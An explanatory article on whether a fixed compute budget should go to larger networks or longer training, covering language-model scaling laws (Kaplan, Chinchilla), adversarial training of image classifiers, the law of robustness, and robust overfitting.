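# Model size or longer training: how to spend a fixed compute budget on adversarial robustness

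## Compute budgets, accuracy scaling rules and adversarial training

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. A larger network needs more computation per training step, so a fixed compute budget forces a choice between a larger network and more training steps. Since 2020, researchers have had quantitative rules for this choice when the goal is ordinary accuracy. Another goal is adversarial robustness, which means the network still answers correctly when someone deliberately alters the input to make it fail. Training for robustness takes several times more computation per step, and the best split for accuracy may not be the best for robustness.

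### What a training budget buys

Model size, N, is the number of parameters in the network. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, a loss function measures how wrong the outputs are, and an optimiser shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The number of samples seen, D, is the number of steps times the batch size, which is the number of examples per step. Training longer means raising D. A sample is an image for an image classifier and a token, meaning a word or a piece of one, for a language model. D includes repeats, so a network that goes through the same 50,000 images 200 times has seen ten million samples.

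Researchers measure the cost in FLOPs, floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. For transformers, the networks behind current language models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a simple estimate. The forward pass, which computes the output, uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, hence 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how the loss would respond to a change in each parameter, costs about twice as much, or 4N. Over D tokens the total is

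C ≈ 6ND.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this estimate with an operation-by-operation count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate. At a fixed C, training length is therefore inversely proportional to model size, so a network half as large can be trained on twice as many tokens.

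### Deriving the best split

To find the best trade one needs to know how the loss depends on both quantities. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. Researchers fit the positive constants A, B, α and β to the results of many training runs.

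Suppose now that compute obeys C = kND, with k = 6 in the case above. Then D = C/(kN), and substituting this leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(k/C)^β·N^β.

A larger N lowers the first penalty and raises the second, since it leaves less compute for samples. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

αA·N^(−α−1) = βB·(k/C)^β·N^(β−1).

Multiplying both sides by N gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At the best split, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by just as much as one per cent more samples. Solving for N, and then for D, gives

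N_opt = G·(C/k)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/k)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

So the best model size grows as C^a and the best number of samples as C^b, where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β), and a + b = 1.

A large data exponent β makes the recommended model size grow faster with compute, which can look like a mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out the same apparent contradiction in the 2020 results, where loss fell faster with data than with parameters, yet the recommendation still favoured larger models. This happens because a penalty that shrinks quickly needs little extra compute to keep pace, so most new compute should go to the penalty that shrinks more slowly. If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, and the other constants only set the ratio between them. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) works through this case with both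 exponents at one third.

### Two rules for accuracy

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers). They found that loss fell slowly with model size, with an exponent of about 0.08, and much faster with the number of steps, with an exponent of 0.76. By the reasoning above, the number of steps should hardly grow. In their fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73, the best number of tokens as C^0.27 and the number of steps as C^0.03, with larger batches accounting for most of the extra tokens. The efficient approach was to train a very large network and stop well before its loss levelled off. Developers followed this approach with GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters and were each trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer.

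Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and reached a different answer. They estimated the exponents a and b in three ways. First, they took the lowest loss that any training run reached at each level of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed budgets and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best size for each budget. Third, they fitted the loss formula directly. All three methods put a and b close to one half, so the number of training tokens should double each time the model size doubles.

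| Fit | a (model size) | b (samples) | Growth in N for tenfold compute | Growth in D for tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× | 1.9× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1× | 3.2× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9× | 3.5× |

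They also compared the two rules at equal compute. For 10^21 FLOPs, the 2020 rule gave a model of about 4.7 billion parameters and their own rule gave one of about 2.8 billion. They trained both with the same batch size, learning rate and model proportions, and the smaller model reached a lower loss. A larger test gave their rule its popular name. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, used the same compute as Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. The smaller model did better in both tests, but the first is the cleaner comparison because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser and a slightly different mixture of data.

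Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with the 2020 study to its learning-rate schedule, which was the same for every training length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result and found other causes: the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up phase at the start of training, and optimiser settings that should vary with model size. After they corrected for these, their exponents agreed with Chinchilla's, and careful learning-rate decay was not essential. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, generated artificial training curves from the Chinchilla formula. They left embeddings out of the parameter count, kept to the small model sizes of the 2020 study, and recovered an exponent close to 0.73. Counting conventions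 and tuning can therefore move a fitted exponent from one half to nearly three quarters. Anyone who reports an unusual exponent for robust training has to rule out such causes first.

### How the Chinchilla rule has fared

The third of the 2022 estimates was faulty because the optimiser had stopped too early. The resulting constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had used 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. The corrected fit has α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which gives a = 0.513 with a standard error of about 0.02. With these constants and Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, the formulas above give an optimal model of about 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is very close to the model the Chinchilla team built.

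Later work has mostly supported the rule in the middle of its range but weakened the case for it at the extremes. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts differed from those implied by the published architectures by up to 15.2 per cent. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. Deliberate errors in the counts had a larger effect when they added a constant to every model's size, because the best ratio then changes as compute grows.

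*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the parabola method, which many laboratories use. The true valley is not exactly a parabola, and when α and β differ, the fitted parabola has its lowest point at a slightly wrong model size. Real experiments also often sample the valley off-centre, which adds to the error. On the published data for Meta's Llama 3, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent, equivalent to wasting 6.5 per cent of the training budget. The penalty is surprisingly small for such a large error because the valley is shallow near its floor. The paper's survey of published exponents matters more for robustness. Across text, images, proteins, audio and games, the exponent a ranges from 0.36 to 0.78. Even visual models fall on both sides of one half, with 0.57 for an image generator and 0.37 for the visual part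 of a multimodal model. The figure of one half was measured on text and may not hold for other kinds of data or other training objectives.

Two further studies concern the formula itself. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, showed that if every run in an experiment has the same ratio of D to N, the two penalties rise and fall together and cannot be separated by fitting, especially when α and β are close. Of the 24 published designs they could check, 13 failed their test for a sufficient spread of ratios. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that adding the penalties misjudges the loss when a network is very large or very small for its data. They raise the sum of the penalties to a fitted power before adding E. A positive power does not change where a positive sum is smallest,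 so the formulas for the best split still hold, but the fitted constants change, and so does the recommended split. The best number of tokens per parameter fell as compute grew on one set of runs, but rose under their fitted law on another. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the new form did about as well as the old one. Growing N and D at roughly the same rate remains a sound default for language models, though no fixed ratio holds for every dataset and scale.

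The scaling rule minimizes loss for a given *training* budget. Developers who expect heavy use of a model often train a smaller one for longer than the rule recommends, because smaller models take less compute to run.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered, within set limits, to make a network get it wrong. Most research on dividing compute for robustness uses image classifiers, and much of it uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, which measures an alteration by its largest single entry. The attacker may therefore change every colour value of every pixel, but none by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The altered picture usually looks the same to a person. The best classifiers get nearly every unaltered CIFAR-10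 picture right, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) noted in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the best accuracy under attack in early 2024 was only about 71 per cent.

Adversarial training, the standard defence, shows the network attacked images during training. Its objective nests one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with no entry of δ larger than 8/255 in size.

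Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration, f_θ the network with parameters θ, and ℓ the loss on a single example. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the alteration within the limit that makes the loss largest. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even under that alteration.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random alteration within the limit. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to find whether increasing or decreasing each colour value would raise the loss. It moves every value by a small fixed amount in that direction, then pulls any value that has passed the limit back to it, which is the projection step. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255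 each. Without projection, these could move a value by as much as 20/255, which is past the limit.

Training on attacked images alone tends to lower accuracy on unaltered ones. The TRADES loss adds a second term to the ordinary loss on the clean image. This term measures how much the network's output changes between the clean image and the attacked one, and its weight determines how much stability matters relative to clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues set the weight to 5.

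Testing needs a stronger attack than training, since a network may learn to resist only the attack it was trained against. AutoAttack, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, runs four different attacks, including improved versions of PGD, and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Robust accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly under attack, and clean accuracy is the share classified correctly without one. A 40-step PGD attack takes much less compute than AutoAttack but gives robust accuracy about one percentage point higher. Gains from a better division of compute can be as small as that, so scores from different attacks are a poor basis for choosing between two networks.

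### What the extra cost changes

An ordinary training step costs about as much as three forward passes: one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass. Bartoldson and colleagues made the same count for a step of adversarial training with ten PGD steps and TRADES:

- Each PGD step takes a forward pass and a backward pass. The attack needs gradients for the image only and not for the parameters, so this backward pass costs about one forward pass instead of two. Ten steps come to 20.
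- The attack compares its results with the network's output on the clean image, which takes 1 more.
- The TRADES loss takes 2 forward passes, one on the clean image and one on the attacked image.
- The final backward pass, which updates the parameters, runs through both images and costs 4.

The total is 27 forward passes against 3, or nine times the price. (Reusing the clean output from the attack would save one pass.)

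Using more compute per step does not by itself favour training a larger network for fewer steps. A step that takes nine times as much compute does so for small and large networks alike, so the increase affects only k, which appears in the formulas only in the quotient C/k. Multiplying k by nine therefore has the same effect as dividing the budget by nine, and it leaves the exponents a and b unchanged. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the optimal model size and number of samples would each shrink by a factor of about three, and the ratio between them would change by about 6 per cent. If α and β were exactly equal, the ratio would not change.

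The argument requires the multiplier to be constant, and it very nearly is for a fixed recipe. In more than 9,000 measurements from their training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues found that compute stayed within one per cent of 7822ND. The constant is far above 9 × 6 = 54 because they trained convolutional networks, which apply each parameter at many positions in the image. The assumption would fail if a recipe gave large networks fewer PGD steps than small ones, or if a comparison counted training steps but ignored the compute used by the attack within each step.

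Different values of α and β would change how N and D should grow with the budget. As a hypothetical example, if robust loss fell with α = 0.25 and β = 0.5, a would be two thirds, and a tenfold budget should go to a network 4.6 times as large that sees 2.2 times as many samples. Exchanging the values of α and β would swap these two factors. Changing only A or B would leave the growth rates the same but shift the best ratio of N to D at every budget. If robust loss were an increasing function of ordinary loss, the same N and D would minimise both, and adversarial training would not need a separate rule. Telling these cases apart requires training runs. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the constants for CIFAR-10 in 2024.

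The derivation also assumes a continuing supply of new examples. Hoffmann's team trained their models on less than one pass through the data, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a long run must show each of them hundreds of times. A larger D may therefore not bring the benefit that the formula predicts. The loss is also not quite the quantity of interest. TRADES mixes clean and attacked performance, and the network with the lowest mixed loss may not be the one that withstands AutoAttack most often. A fair comparison has to count the compute used to generate attacks during training, hold total FLOPs fixed, and measure robust accuracy directly to find which N and D make it highest.

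## 2018 to 2021: The case for larger networks and the case for more data

The first studies of size and data in robust training did not hold total compute fixed. Some researchers enlarged their networks, saw robustness rise, and concluded that robust networks have to be big. Others proved that a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an ordinary one. Under a fixed budget, a larger network leaves less compute for training on more examples.

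### Small networks under attack

An early hint came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that classifiers usually sort into 1,000 categories. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained versions of a classifier ranging from half to twice its normal size, each with and without adversarial examples. Robustness peaked at an intermediate size without adversarial examples, but with them it kept rising up to the largest network the researchers could train, with some exceptions when the attack took several steps.

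*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD training the standard defence and gave the best-known argument for larger networks. To classify clean images, a network only has to draw a boundary between points. If an attacker can change every pixel value by up to ε, each point becomes a small box, and the boundary has to pass between the boxes without cutting any. That can require a much more complicated boundary, and so a network with more capacity.

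They tested the idea on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters in each layer and the number of hidden units. Most of the parameters connect the last convolutional layer to the hidden layer, so each doubling roughly quadruples the total, starting from about 12,500. Reading from the published chart, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) later reported in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that robust test accuracy jumped from about 10 per cent to about 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95 per cent at around 3 million.

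The smallest networks classified digits accurately when trained on clean images. Under PGD training, they learned to predict the same digit every time, which reduced their accuracy on clean images to 10 per cent and gave them no useful robustness.

This is strong evidence for a minimum size, because the small networks had settled on a constant answer and more steps of the same training would probably not have helped. The experiment is much less informative about networks above that minimum. Each training step used less compute for the smaller networks, and Mądry and colleagues describe no extra training to make up the difference. The rise from 90 to 95 per cent therefore came with both roughly sixteen times as many parameters and a large increase in compute.

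On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide. A residual network is a convolutional network whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it. The loss under attack again fell as capacity rose. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly, but only 45.8 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack. They expected still larger networks to do better.

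*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputed that the gain from capacity was real. Widening a seven-layer network made it harder to fool with attacks transferred from other networks, but it remained vulnerable to the CW attack, which Carlini and Wagner had designed as a separate optimisation problem. The objection is weaker for networks trained on PGD examples. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with the CW loss function, their CIFAR-10 network was 46.8 per cent accurate, about the same as under ordinary PGD.

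### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, extended the argument to much larger networks. They started with ResNet-152, a 152-layer residual network, and added layers until they had 638. They trained each network only on attacked images, using 30 PGD steps per image, and tested it with 2,000. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 colour scale. It had to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake at all.

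| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Increasing depth from ResNet-152 to ResNet-338 raised robust accuracy by 2.4 percentage points under adversarial training. Under ordinary training, it raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, with almost no gain beyond ResNet-200. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training.

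Unlike this summary, the table shows that clean accuracy also rose with depth in the adversarially trained networks, by 5.1 points from the shallowest to the deepest, slightly more than robust accuracy did. Extra depth helped these networks on both clean and attacked images because training on attacked images was harder and left room for improvement.

Every network trained for 110 epochs, or passes through the training images, so ResNet-638 used roughly four times as much compute as ResNet-152, and it gained 4.5 points of robust accuracy. They also trained ResNet-152 with only 5 PGD steps per image, and it reached 37.8 per cent. A PGD step takes the compute of 2 forward passes and the final update takes 3, as counted in the previous section, so going from 5 steps to 30 raises the total per image from 13 to 63. That is nearly five times the compute for 4.4 points, a similar return to that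 from extra depth. But the stronger attack lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points, while depth raised it. So when a robust ImageNet network already trains on a reasonably strong attack, adding depth looks like a better use of compute than adding PGD steps. They did not test longer training.

Some gains required no extra compute. ResNet-152 scored 39.2 per cent before Xie and Yuille changed how its normalisation layers behaved in the last ten epochs, which added 3.0 points. Halving the batch size from 4,096 to 2,048 added another 1.1 points without changing the number of samples seen. These effects are as large as the gap between neighbouring networks in the table. As with the rival scaling laws for language models, a comparison of sizes can be misleading if the settings suit one size better than another.

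### The law of robustness

These experiments left open whether robustness requires large networks or the small ones had merely trained badly. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, under certain conditions, robustness does require a large network. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. If L is small, a small alteration to the input cannot change the output much.

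Their theorem concerns n training examples, each with d input values, and a family of functions with p parameters. It makes three assumptions:

- The functions depend smoothly on their parameters, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any slowly changing function is nearly constant over most inputs. Formally, the probability that f differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on a sphere have this property.
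- The labels contain noise, so that even the best possible predictor has an average squared error σ² above zero.

Suppose a function fits the training data with an error clearly below σ², which means that it has memorised some of the noise. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

L ≥ constant × √(nd/p).

Fitting n points takes only about n parameters, but at p = n the lower bound on L is of order √d, so the network is far from smooth. To bring L down to a constant, the network needs about nd parameters. Between n and nd parameters, quadrupling p halves the bound. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 training images and d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, nd is about 154 million.

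The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are randomly 1 or −1, and f is a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Because f is nearly constant over most inputs, it takes at least one of these two values with probability below about exp(−d/L²). The chance that f fits all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This chance is tiny unless L² is at least of order nd/p.

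Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the requirement is close to the best possible. A sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each training point and scaled to its label, fits the data with a constant L and uses n(d + 1) parameters.

They compared the law with Mądry's MNIST results, and stressed that the comparison was speculative. Images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so d should be an effective dimension well below 784. With a value between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters, while the robust networks in the experiment had 200,000 to 3 million. For ImageNet they assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, which gave at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks at the time had only 100 million to 1 billion. The ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. They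 also cited an estimate of about 40, which with their count of 14 million images would give nd ≈ 560 million, a size existing networks had already reached.

The law gives no rule for dividing a compute budget. Unlike D, n counts only distinct training examples, and the theorem does not include training steps or FLOPs. The law also applies only to functions that have fitted the noise in their training data. As Bubeck and Sellke noted, it does not apply to a network that stops training before that point. It also may not apply to a network that rarely sees the same example twice. Finally, the law relates smoothness to training error, while robust accuracy measures performance on new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the law and robust accuracy a "fantastic open problem".

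### Later work on the law

Researchers have since tested how much the law depends on its assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and proves a bound for any distribution on a bounded region, with L growing as n^(1/d). This bound is very weak in high dimensions. With the n and d of CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the original bound still holds under a weaker form of concentration, which allows inputs with heavier tails, as long as the parameter count times a logarithmic factor is at most about 61 times the number of examples. A smooth fit in high dimensions needs far more parameters than that. In that case the guaranteed bound falls to about n√d/p, so keeping L constant requires only about n√d parameters instead of nd. For CIFAR-10, this would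 lower the figure from 154 million to about 2.8 million, before constants and logarithms. Peter also constructed a distribution for which the weaker bound is the true one when there are vastly more parameters than examples. The required network size is therefore sensitive to the shape of the data. Reaching that size doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter notes that Bombari and colleagues showed in 2023 that one simple type of model, which trains only the last layer on top of random features, stays non-robust however large it becomes.

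More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up the open problem about new images. No predictor can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data, with or without an attacker. On the training data, an attacker who can move an input by a distance ρ changes the output by at most Lρ, so the error under attack is at most (√e + Lρ)², where e is the clean training error. If a network has fitted the noise and is also smooth, this training error is small, so the network can look robust during training and do worse on new data. For example, with σ² = 0.04, e = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the training error under attack is at most 0.0225, and the expected error on new data is at least 0.0175 higher. Their bound on L kept the order n^(1/d) when they considered all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, but also depended on ρ and on the sample size when they considered only functions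 with small error. Their results do not involve training compute.

A theorem about language models also favours larger models, though in a very different setting. It concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied a one-layer transformer with simplified attention that learns linear regression tasks in context. They proved that the largest shift in the task distribution the model can tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of the dimension of its attention heads. On synthetic tasks the fitted exponent was 0.453, close to one half, and tests on 21 pretrained models gave qualitative support. The theorem covers changes in the mix of tasks rather than attacks on single inputs, and it does not account for the length of pretraining.

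### Why robustness can need more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) began from the finding that a wide residual network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 fitted the whole training set even under attack, but reached only 47 per cent robust accuracy on new images. Its clean accuracy on new images was about 87 per cent. More capacity did not seem likely to fix this poor robust generalization, because the network was already large enough to be robust on its training images.

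They explained this with a model that can be solved exactly. Each example has a label y, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Its input x is y times a fixed mean vector θ, plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s in every coordinate. The learner is not given θ. It multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results into a vector w. It then classifies a new input by the sign of its score, which is the input's inner product with w.

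In an example with d = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, every entry of θ is 1 or −1 and the noise is s = 4. Each coordinate is mostly noise, but together the 3,072 coordinates identify the class reliably. An attacker can move each coordinate by up to ε = 0.5. The best attack moves each one against the sign of the matching entry of w, which lowers the score of a correctly classified input by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Noise in w increases this sum, and therefore the effect of the attack, but doesn't raise the average score of 3,072.

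| Training examples | Spread of the score (standard deviation) | Largest drop the attacker can cause | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 914 | 5,050 | under 0.1% | 98% |
| 4 | 496 | 2,750 | near 0 | 26% |
| 10 | 357 | 2,010 | near 0 | 0.2% |
| Unlimited | 222 | 1,540 | near 0 | near 0 |

Training on one example gives nearly perfect ordinary accuracy, but the attacker defeats the resulting classifier almost every time. With ten examples, enough of the noise averages out to make the classifier robust. The last row shows that a robust classifier exists, so training on one example failed to produce it only for lack of data.

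The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues covers every learning method. If the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4), a single example still suffices for an ordinary error of at most 1 per cent, but a robust error of 1 per cent takes on the order of ε²√d examples. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d, no algorithm can get its expected robust error much below one half, the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer. This is because, after so few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ has only small entries. If all of them are below ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from one class and add it to the other, and both classes then look to the learner like the same random noise.

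The constants are loose. For noise of at most d^(1/4)/32, the paper proves that 64ε²√d examples suffice, or 222 for d = 3,072 and ε = 0.25. Its lower bound at that dimension is less than one example. The theorem does establish how the gap grows with dimension, and the table shows that for a simple classifier the gap is already wide at the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image.

In this model a linear classifier is as robust as any other, so a bigger network would waste compute. In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, the type of classifier matters. Every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 removes any alteration smaller than 1 and needs only one example. MNIST images are nearly black and white, so rounding should help there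 too. A fixed rounding layer at the front of the network did greatly reduce the number of examples it needed, even though such a layer can only lower the network's capacity. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference. MNIST, which had provided the clearest evidence for a minimum network size, is thus an unusually easy case for this kind of robustness, and a suitable structure can provide some of the benefit of a larger network there.

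They also trained real networks on subsets of three datasets. The largest was SVHN, with more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. As the subsets grew, clean accuracy on SVHN levelled off well before robust accuracy did. For each subset they reported the best result over several network sizes and training settings, so the curves show how accuracy depends on the amount of data but not on the amount of compute.

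Their sample count, like the n in the law of robustness, includes only distinct examples. The case for more data therefore supports longer training only when new examples are available for the extra steps.

### Depth, width and compute

In the experiments on size, Mądry's team widened their networks, while Xie and Yuille made theirs deeper. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, a study that trained more than 1,200 networks. It is one of the few studies in this line of work to hold FLOPs fixed, though it measured them per forward pass and used them to compare network shapes.

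A wide residual network has three stages, each with its own depth (the number of blocks) and width (the number of channels, set by a widening factor). Huang and colleagues trained 343 networks with different depths and 512 with different widths on CIFAR-10. Adding blocks or channels did not reliably improve robustness. The rank correlation with robust accuracy was 0.56 for depth and 0.22 for width, where 1 would mean that the larger network is always more robust. Robust accuracy varied considerably among networks with the same compute, and the best ones had less of their depth and width in the last stage.

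They then traded width for depth at fixed FLOPs. Robust accuracy rose as the networks became deeper and narrower, peaked when the ratio of total blocks to the sum of the widening factors was about 7 to 3, and fell quickly beyond that. Standard wide residual networks are much wider than this. Reshaping them to this ratio raised robust accuracy by about 2 points with about half the parameters. Scaling up the standard shape achieved less. WRN-28-10, with 36.5 million parameters, scored 51.7 per cent against AutoAttack, while WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters and over seven times the compute per image, scored 52.8 per cent.

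Networks with similar parameter counts can also require different amounts of compute. Two of the networks tested, WRN-34-12 and WRN-34-R, have 66.5 and 68.1 million parameters, but WRN-34-R takes twice as many FLOPs per image because it distributes its capacity differently across the stages. It was also more robust, with 53.2 per cent against 52.0. In the formula C = kND, the factor k therefore depends on a network's shape. If a study changes the shape along with N, a gain that came from better proportions, or from extra compute that the parameter count does not reflect, can be mistaken for an effect of size.

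### The comparison that was missing

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) noted that nobody had isolated the effect of capacity on robustness, and asked how capacity traded off against processing power and training time. By 2021 the evidence on capacity was much better, but the trade-off was still an open question. Neither the work on larger networks nor the work on more data had fixed the total FLOPs and varied N against D.

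The ImageNet experiment came close to testing whether depth or longer training is the better use of compute. ResNet-638 took about four times as much compute as ResNet-152, so an equal-compute comparison would have trained ResNet-152 for about 460 epochs instead of 110. If that run had matched ResNet-638's 46.7 per cent, depth would have had no advantage in robustness. If it had stayed near 42 per cent, the case for larger networks would have been much stronger. Xie and Yuille trained every network for the same number of epochs, so their results are compatible with both outcomes.

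The shortage of images in CIFAR-10 would have affected the same test, because adversarial training for too long on a limited dataset lowers robust accuracy on new images.

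## 2020 to 2023: Why longer training failed, and how generated data made it work

In ordinary training, extra epochs rarely do much harm. Even after a network fits every training image, its performance on new ones can hold steady or keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) reported a different pattern, which they called robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. When they used adversarial training on a fixed set of images, their networks eventually got worse at resisting attacks on new images while still getting better at resisting attacks on the training images. A developer with compute to spare therefore could not simply train a smaller network for longer.

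### Where robust accuracy turns down

Their main run, which lasted 200 epochs, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment with WRN-28-10 and a ten-step PGD attack. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, fell to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust accuracy on the test images jumped shortly after the first cut, peaked at 56.8 per cent, and then fell to 48.6 per cent. The loss on attacked training images kept falling throughout.

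The same thing happened on every dataset tested. These accuracies are 100 minus the reported error rates, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Robust accuracy at its peak | Robust accuracy at the end | Clean accuracy at the robust peak | Clean accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
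| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The ImageNet row is the least certain because it comes from further training of a robust network that other researchers had released, and the results varied widely from epoch to epoch. On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy was slightly higher at the end of training than when robustness peaked, so the best training length depended on whether the goal was robustness or clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robustness peaked soon after the halfway point, while clean accuracy still improved slightly in the second half.

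Rice and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules on ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, and none made long training work. With smoother schedules, robust accuracy changed more gradually but still fell after its peak. Every smoother schedule, including one that ran for 500 epochs, had a lower peak than the schedule with sudden cuts. Extending a cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate rises and then falls, from 200 epochs to 300 lowered both the peak and the final robust accuracy. With sudden cuts, moving the first cut from epoch 60 to epoch 100 raised the peak by only 0.7 percentage points.

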